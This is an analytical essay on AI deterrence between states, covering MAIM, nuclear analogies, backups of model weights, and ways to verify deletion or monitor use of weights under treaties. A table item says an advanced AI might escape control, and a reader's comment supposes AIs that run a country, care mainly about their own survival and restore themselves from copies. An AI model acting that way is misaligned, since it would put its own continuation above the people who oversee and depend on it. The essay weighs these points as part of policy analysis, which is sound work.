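Hendrycks and Khoja think that if a state fortifies its project and also refuses inspections and negotiations, its rivals could reasonably conclude that it is hostile. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, Khoja suggests that states should preserve mutual vulnerability even if projects come to need less concentrated computing or their weights become harder to steal. States might do this by agreeing to keep their chips in a few large places. A state that followed this advice strictly would also avoid scattering backups of its weights.

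The ABM Treaty supports only part of this argument. It kept cities vulnerable but did not require either country to leave its weapons vulnerable. Both went on putting missiles in submarines, and the treaty allowed the United States to defend a field of missile silos in North Dakota. If a stored model is like a retaliatory missile, the treaty's history supports protecting it. The treaty supports leaving the model exposed only if the model is more like a missile shield, which would let its owner attack without fear of retaliation.

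Hendrycks and colleagues think a superintelligence could be like that shield. It might make the oceans "transparent" so that submarines couldn't hide, find every mobile missile launcher, or design a defence that works. No model has done any of these things. Their comparison therefore applies best to a project close to superintelligence, and poorly to a company's backup of a model that writes software and answers questions.

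The treaty also dealt with large radars and interceptor sites, which took years to build and were visible to satellites. Large clusters of chips are similarly slow to build and easy to see, unlike backup copies of weights. States could plausibly agree to leave the clusters vulnerable, so the argument from the treaty is much stronger for the hardware than for the weights.

### Whether MAIM has to work like nuclear deterrence

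Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that they think make nuclear deterrence work, and find that MAIM doesn't clearly meet any of them.

| Condition for nuclear deterrence | Does MAIM meet it? |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows which act will bring retaliation | No. AI advances in small steps, so it is hard to say which one goes too far |
| The defender can see the attack coming | No. A project may be secret, and its abilities are hard to judge from outside |
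| The defender knows who attacked | No. An AI could imitate another country's hackers |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Unclear. Nobody knows what future AI attacks could do |
| Retaliation will almost certainly succeed | Unclear. The owner can rebuild data centres or move its training |
| The weapons won't act on their own | Unclear. An advanced AI might escape control |
| Both sides understand all of this | No. Governments don't yet act as if MAIM were in force |

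Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM rests on preemption, so it doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike and retaliate. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that the victim doesn't have to know who attacked, because a state that expects somebody to wreck its project already has a reason not to start. They add that nuclear deterrence has lasted without ever fully meeting its supposed conditions.

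They are right about the surviving means of retaliation and about identifying the attacker, but their reply makes another item on the list more important. A threat to stop a project works only if the state making it can see the project coming and judge its danger in time to act. Khoja concedes in a comment that Wildeford and Delaney have found real reasons why nuclear deterrence is much more stable than MAIM, but says they overstate the difficulties.

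The owner of the data centre can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that living with American superintelligence is less dangerous than testing the threat. A saboteur has less to fear if it expects to stay anonymous, but it could rarely do so after a missile strike.

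### When both rivals have backups, and when only one does

Suppose first that the United States and China each have a model of about the same strength, with copies in many places. Neither can deprive the other of its model, so neither gains much by trying, and Wohlstetter's reasoning seems to apply. Khoja reaches a similar conclusion in a comment that starts from MAIM. The gap between a state's AI and its rival's is what alarms it, so the state has less reason to sabotage the rival if the gap is small and everyone expects it to stay small.

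*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives another reason to think a second strong model would help. Tan studies a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a failure would ruin both sides. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and each side expects to lose 50 from a possible catastrophe, whoever causes it. The winner gets 50 and the loser gets −50. If the expected loss from catastrophe rises to 500, they get −400 and −500. The gap is still 100, so the larger danger gives neither state a reason to slow down.

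Nuclear retaliation is different because a state can usually avoid it by not attacking. In Tan's model of the race, holding back doesn't protect a state from its rival's mistakes, but sharing enough of the prize removes the pressure to deploy a dangerous system. If the state that came second had a comparable system worth 80, the gap between first and second place would shrink from 100 to 20.

However, backups protect the models but not the data centres. Suppose each country has 100,000 chips, and one destroys 95% of the other's without losing any of its own. Both still have their models, but the attacker can now run twenty times as many copies as its rival. Each country might therefore want to strike first, as in the gunfight. This is a serious problem for MAIM, under which both countries' data centres are meant to stay vulnerable.

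MAIM's best defence here is that a nuclear power whose data centres were bombed would still have its nuclear weapons, so the attacker couldn't count on escaping retaliation. The Cold War also suggests that mutual vulnerability doesn't always lead to war. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university teaching page, describes a "delicate balance" from 1953 to 1961, when each superpower could have disarmed the other by striking first. Neither did, but nine years without a strike is not much evidence of safety when a single strike would be disastrous.

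If the United States has a backed-up model and China has nothing comparable, secure reserves can't reassure both sides. China can't destroy the American model, and the United States can use it to pull further ahead. The argument for MAIM is the better one in this case. If the model had stayed vulnerable, China could have threatened to destroy it, and the Americans would have had a reason to negotiate. But China would have had to use that threat before the copies spread, because afterwards it could threaten only the chips.

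The closest nuclear parallel is the period of American advantage. The same teaching page counts 1945–1952 as an American monopoly (the Soviet Union had a bomb from 1949, but few ways to deliver it) and 1962–1967 as American superiority. The United States didn't attack in either period. Winter-Levy says that American leaders in the early years didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

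The Soviet Union responded to its nuclear weakness by racing to build more weapons. In 1962 it also secretly put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for having so few that could reach the United States from home. That brought the two countries closer to nuclear war than they had ever been. A state without a strong AI model might take similar risks to get one, or to gain some other leverage over the leading state.

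| Situation | "Secure models on both sides prevent attacks" | "Vulnerable projects restrain both sides" |
|---|---|---|
| Both have similar, backed-up models | Largely true of attacks on the models, but not of attacks on data centres | Could restrain the next model, but gives each side a reason to strike the other's chips first |
| Only one has a backed-up model | Fails, because the other side has no reserve | Works only before the copies spread; afterwards it depends on the chips |

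Protecting models works well once rivals are roughly equal, but leaving projects vulnerable works better while one of them is trying to get far ahead. A government can't easily switch from the first policy to the second, because it can't make a widely copied model vulnerable again.

### Why nuclear weapons may matter more than the model

If the country without a model is China or Russia, it still has hundreds or thousands of nuclear warheads. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that these would keep it safe from conquest even if its rival had a superintelligence. To conquer it, the rival would have to destroy nearly all the warheads in a surprise attack or build an almost perfect defence, and Fearon thinks neither is likely.

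A surprise attack would have to hit submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work together on the first attempt, without a full test beforehand. The defender could make the task harder with decoys, or by keeping missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy ships and submarines. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a city. Fearon asks why smugglers who can move huge volumes of drugs couldn't also move small nuclear devices.

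Lalwani and Winter-Levy point out that even a strike that destroyed 95% of Russia's or China's warheads would leave enough to do vast damage. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that presents superintelligence as more worrying than they do, puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, so 5% would be about 30.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how little a large advantage in other kinds of power achieves against a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has 7% of the United States' population, 2% of China's, and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is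 weaker.

If Fearon is right, a rival's surviving model is much less frightening. It might make the rival richer and improve its conventional weapons, but it wouldn't let the rival take over another nuclear power. A government that believed this could worry less about missing the window for denial, because its own nuclear-armed submarines would protect it whatever happened to anyone's weights.

The argument depends on countries having time to adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. If AI greatly speeds up research, an adversary might find new ways to defeat such weapons faster than anyone can replace them. Winter-Levy likewise thinks dangerous periods could follow if AI advances faster than states can respond. Some responses are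 quick and simple, though, such as decoys or netting over roads to hide mobile launchers. Cyberattacks on the networks that carry launch orders may be a greater danger, because even a few hours' delay could give an attacker time to hunt down the remaining missiles.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give their owners time. China could use that time to strengthen its forces with its own AI, so the United States probably couldn't disarm it. Russia has almost no AI industry and, according to the essay, will probably fall so far behind that its weapons eventually stop protecting it. If so, an American model that survived an attack would matter far more to Russia than to China.

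Rendall and colleagues warn that even unfounded fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon thinks a deliberate attack out of the blue is unlikely, but that two governments in an intense crisis might each fear that the other was about to strike.

A reader's comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that backups could weaken nuclear deterrence itself. If AIs ran a country and cared mainly about their own survival, they might accept losing 99% of it, because they could restore themselves from copies and rebuild. The author replies that a government that values its citizens' lives is much easier to deter, but worries that leaders who are safe themselves, and whose automated economy no longer needs many workers, might become more willing to risk everyone else's lives.

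## Whether a state can prove it has given up its copies

Two rivals might try to reach an agreement instead of using force. One could offer to delete a dangerous model if the other deleted its own or called off an attack. But once copies have spread, an attacker can't destroy them all, and even an owner that deleted every copy would have trouble proving it. Negotiators, like attackers, therefore have to act before the copies spread.

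A state also gains little by deleting every copy of its model. If its rival still suspects it of keeping one, it remains a target, just as it would if it had secretly kept a copy, but it no longer has the model. Unless inspectors can tell these two cases apart, the state has little reason to delete anything, and its rival has little reason to believe that it did.

### Why the copies are so hard to count

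Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Even ordinary training leaves many copies, so inspectors need a complete list of the drives that ever held one, and that list has to come from the developer.

Tamper-proof logs of every saved file would help, but the developer might get the weights out without creating a log entry. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing, so someone who measures them closely enough may be able to work out the weights. Barnett points out that a developer would find it much easier than an outsider to extract weights from secure hardware. Most computer security assumes that the owner wants to keep the file in the building, but in this case the owner may want to take a copy out.

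Someone may also have copied the weights before the monitoring began. If a developer trains a model for three months and then lets inspectors in, even perfect monitoring from that day on can't show whether anyone took a copy earlier.

### Proving that one device is empty

Ordinary deletion software gives poor evidence that data has been erased, even from a single drive. Hao, Clarke and Zorzo (2014), in *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability*, note that such programs report only success or failure, and the user has to take the result on trust.

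Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), describe a better test. The inspector fills the device's memory with random data and asks for it back. Suppose a device has exactly 1,000 bits of memory. The inspector sends 1,000 random bits, and the device has to return all of them. If it secretly keeps 20 bits of its old data, it has room for only 980 new ones. It can't compress random bits, because they have no pattern, so it has to guess the rest. Its chance of passing is at most

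2⁹⁸⁰ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

Each extra bit that the device keeps halves its chance of passing the erasure test. A one-terabyte model has eight trillion bits, so a device that kept the whole file would have practically no chance.

Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also give a version in which the device returns only a short code. It calculates the code from all the random data, using the last few bits to arrive as the key, so it can't start early. On a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds and calculating the code took 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the method.

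The proof depends on the inspector knowing exactly how much memory the device has. If a drive labelled 20 terabytes holds 21, it can pass the test and keep a one-terabyte model. The proof also assumes that nobody has modified the hardware and that the device gets no outside help. A drive with a hidden connection to another computer could store the random data there and fetch it when the inspector asked for it. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the device's radio to prevent this. They designed the test to clear malicious software off cheap sensors, but a government that builds its own data centres has far more ways to cheat.

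Newer versions don't need the device to be as isolated. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes methods from 2024 that time the device's answers, so that help from a distant computer would arrive too late. In the paper's example, an inspector can confirm that 90% of an eight-kilobyte memory is empty, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fooled. The percentage depends on the memory's size, but if it were the same for a 20-terabyte drive, the remaining 10% could hold two copies of a one-terabyte model. These methods also aren't designed to stop a forensic laboratory from recovering traces of the old data.

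Inspectors could avoid most of these problems by watching the drive go through a shredder. But shredding a drive, or proving perfectly that it was erased, is not evidence about any other drive. The owner can first copy the model to a drive kept elsewhere and then pass the test without cheating. To know that no other copy exists, inspectors would have to check every drive in the world.

### How inspectors checked South Africa's bombs

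South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It finished six bombs and took them apart before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed this only in March 1993, so the IAEA had to verify the end of a weapons programme without having seen any of the bombs.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could verify that South Africa had given up its nuclear weapons largely because uranium can't be copied. *Nuclear Verification in South Africa* (1995), by IAEA officials Adolf von Baeckmann, Gary Dillon and Demetrius Perricos, describes the work. Inspectors went through years of operating records from the plant that had enriched the uranium and compared South Africa's declared stock with what the plant could have produced. The figures didn't match at first, but after further investigation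 the agency judged them consistent. South Africa also let inspectors visit almost any site they asked for.

The method relies on a simple balance. Enrichment separates natural uranium into a product with more of the isotope uranium-235 and waste with less, but the total stays the same:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

Suppose a plant secretly makes 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 and leaves waste containing 0.3%. It needs about 21.8 tonnes of natural uranium, which contain 155 kilograms of uranium-235. Of this, 90 kilograms end up in the product and 65 in the waste. If the country declares only half of the product, 45 kilograms of uranium-235 are unaccounted for. It could claim that they are still in the waste, but the waste would then have to be about 0.5% uranium-235, which inspectors can check by taking samples.

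Real balances are less exact. In 1996 the American government reported that its plutonium records and its measured stocks differed by 2.8 tonnes, about 2.5% of all the plutonium it had ever made or acquired. That is enough for 350 bombs, using the IAEA's figure of eight kilograms a bomb. Even a rough balance, though, limits how much material a country could be hiding.

Model weights have no such balance, because copying a file uses up no raw material and produces no waste. A developer's records may show how much computing went into training a model, but not how many copies exist. Overlooking even one copy would be a large error, because that copy contains the whole model.

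An inspection that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that a state has no hidden files than that it has no hidden uranium. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a state is hiding something. If inspectors would find a hidden stock of uranium 90% of the time and they find nothing, the rival should lower its estimate to about 4%. If they would find a hidden drive only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 29%.

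South Africa destroyed thousands of technical documents about its bombs, but nobody could rule out that an engineer had kept a set. The inspectors could accept that risk because the documents are useless without uranium. Model weights are likewise useless without chips, so most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on chips.

### Monitoring the use of a model

If nobody can show that a dangerous model has been deleted, inspectors can at least try to show that nobody is running it. Barnett thinks that a developer who trains such a model should, at a minimum, have its inference monitored. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that the chips run only approved models. Researchers who study how to remove particular data from a trained model have also turned from verifying deletion to verifying use. *ZK-APEX* (2025) offers a way to prove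 that a service uses the cleaned-up model, but treats physically deleting the old weights as a separate problem.

An inspector can check that an owner is running an approved model by repeating some of its work. The owner declares each request and answer, and the inspector runs a sample of the requests again on the approved weights. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that the answers match to the last bit, even across several types of Nvidia chip. The inspector has to know the weights, the hardware, the software version, how the model is divided among the chips, and how many requests they process together. Without exact matching, owners could blame small differences on random noise or use them to hide messages.

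*If you can't trust then verify* proposes running these checks on only a small part of the traffic, inside a secure environment. The checking computer reports only whether the exchange was within the treaty and whether it could reproduce the result, so the inspector sees nothing else. Small samples can be enough. If one request in a thousand is forbidden, a random sample of 5,000 has a 99.3% chance of including at least one forbidden request.

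Inspectors also need to know whether the chips are doing any work that the owner hasn't declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into an AI chip, then taught a program to recognize idling and inference without showing it any forbidden work. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals in which the chip was training a model, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. But the program needs complete recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings it learned from, it wrongly flagged 99.97% of them. The experiment tested for hidden training, so it isn't evidence that the current would reveal a banned model running in place of an approved one.

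None of these methods reaches a chip that inspectors don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. But Baker and colleagues designed the system for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they warn that a small deployment could hide within the sensors' margin of error and that few people would need to know about it.

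A whistleblower is more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, a secret project with 200 staff has an 87% chance of being exposed. A hidden copy run by five people on a few dozen chips has a 5% chance.

### Bringing the chips to inspected sites

Inspectors could also try to monitor as many chips as possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to declared sites, and would update their declarations at least every 90 days. An international body would track new chips from the factory onwards. If inspectors couldn't tell what a site's chips were doing,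 the owner would have to switch them off.

Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily and clusters of 10,000 without much trouble. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. This is a serious gap in detecting hidden copies, because a few dozen H100s can run a frontier model and smaller models need fewer.

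The draft also bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and further training of existing models above 10²³. By the paper's figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the first limit and 73 days to reach the second. A state with a secret copy could therefore improve it considerably on a cluster the state doesn't have to declare under the treaty.

Scher and colleagues accept that it is too late to control some models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit and had released many of the weights, so the draft tries only to prevent major changes to these models. They consider the models safe enough to leave in use. If someone had already trained a dangerous one, they say, a treaty would also have to control inference, with more invasive inspections.

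Moving chips to declared sites also makes them easier to disable if their owner breaks the treaty, which the draft counts as an advantage. The treaty would thus restore some of the ability to stop a rival's project that states lost because weights can be copied. A state could keep its backups, but it would know that its rivals could find and disable nearly all the chips it needed to use them widely.

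### Rules that begin before training

Inspectors would have a much easier job if they were on site before the first weights existed. They would then only have to show that nothing had left one building, instead of searching a whole country for a file.

Custody rules could limit where copies are kept and require the developer to encrypt them. Baker and colleagues mention a version in which only chips with built-in monitoring can decrypt the weights. The two governments could each hold part of the key, so neither could decrypt a copy alone. If they later agreed to give up the model, they could destroy the key in front of each other and make every encrypted copy useless at once. This would work only if nobody had kept the whole key or an unencrypted copy.

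The network connections need watching too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every data cable into or out of the building. The tap hashes everything that passes, recording a short code that changes if the data changes. An auditor can later pick a hash and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. A separate device removes any messages hidden in the timing of the signals. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

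Hashes can also help inspectors track the model itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secure hardware that hashes the weights after training and again during use, to confirm that they match. It estimated that this was one to four years away. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), chips could issue receipts that account for all their work and idle time. A developer could add up the receipts to show that it had not trained a model above some limit.

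Cable taps can't stop someone from walking out with a drive. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's former missile factories. They could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. But a one-terabyte memory card is the size of a fingernail, so guards at a data centre would have to search people. Even if they did, a developer might extract the weights by measuring the chips' emissions.

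Inspections also create a risk of theft. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires American and Chinese inspectors to be physically present and give written approval before any training run above 10²² operations. The inspectors may not take storage devices away, but the developer must give checkpoints to the international body on request, and each checkpoint is another copy that someone could steal.

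| Substitute for proof of deletion | What it would detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring inference | Undeclared or forbidden work on known chips | Copies in storage, and anything on unknown chips |
| Moving chips to inspected sites | Large hidden clusters, and so widespread use of a secret copy | Clusters of a few dozen chips |
| Custody rules from before training | Weights leaving through the building's cables or gates | Copies of older models, and weights that insiders extract by unusual means |

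Custody rules do the most to control the copies themselves, but states have to agree on them earliest. A saboteur can still do some damage on the last day of training, when custody rules would come too late because the owner may already have checkpoints abroad. The equipment also has to be ready in time. Baker and colleagues think states could start using whistleblowers and interviews with little preparation, but expect the technical methods to be easy to evade until researchers make substantial progress.

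### Whether governments would allow the inspections

Barnett considers it a major obstacle that powerful states may refuse intrusive inspections, particularly of military data centres and secret research programmes. Even a state that is complying with a treaty might not want foreign officials near its military computers. Inspectors who can examine a model's weights might also steal them, which is why Baker and colleagues put so much effort into checks that keep models and data confidential.

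A state's refusal to admit inspectors could count as a violation, as it can in nuclear inspections. That rule is reasonable for a large data centre on a declared list, but much less so for model weights, because a copy could be in any government office or private house, and no state would agree to let inspectors search them all.

Barnett and Scher and colleagues both cite the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's nuclear forces despite deep distrust. The first treaty led to hundreds of inspections in its early years. But the inspectors mostly counted missiles, bombers and warheads, which are large and few, and they didn't need to see the other side's weapon designs. START is therefore a good precedent for counting chips at declared sites, but a poor one for searching a country for a file.

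Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet, and expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Barnett suggests starting with less intrusive evidence, such as satellite images, electricity supplies and the paperwork for chip sales. Governments could use this evidence to estimate how many chips a rival has, and so how widely it could use a hidden model, without having to search for the model itself.
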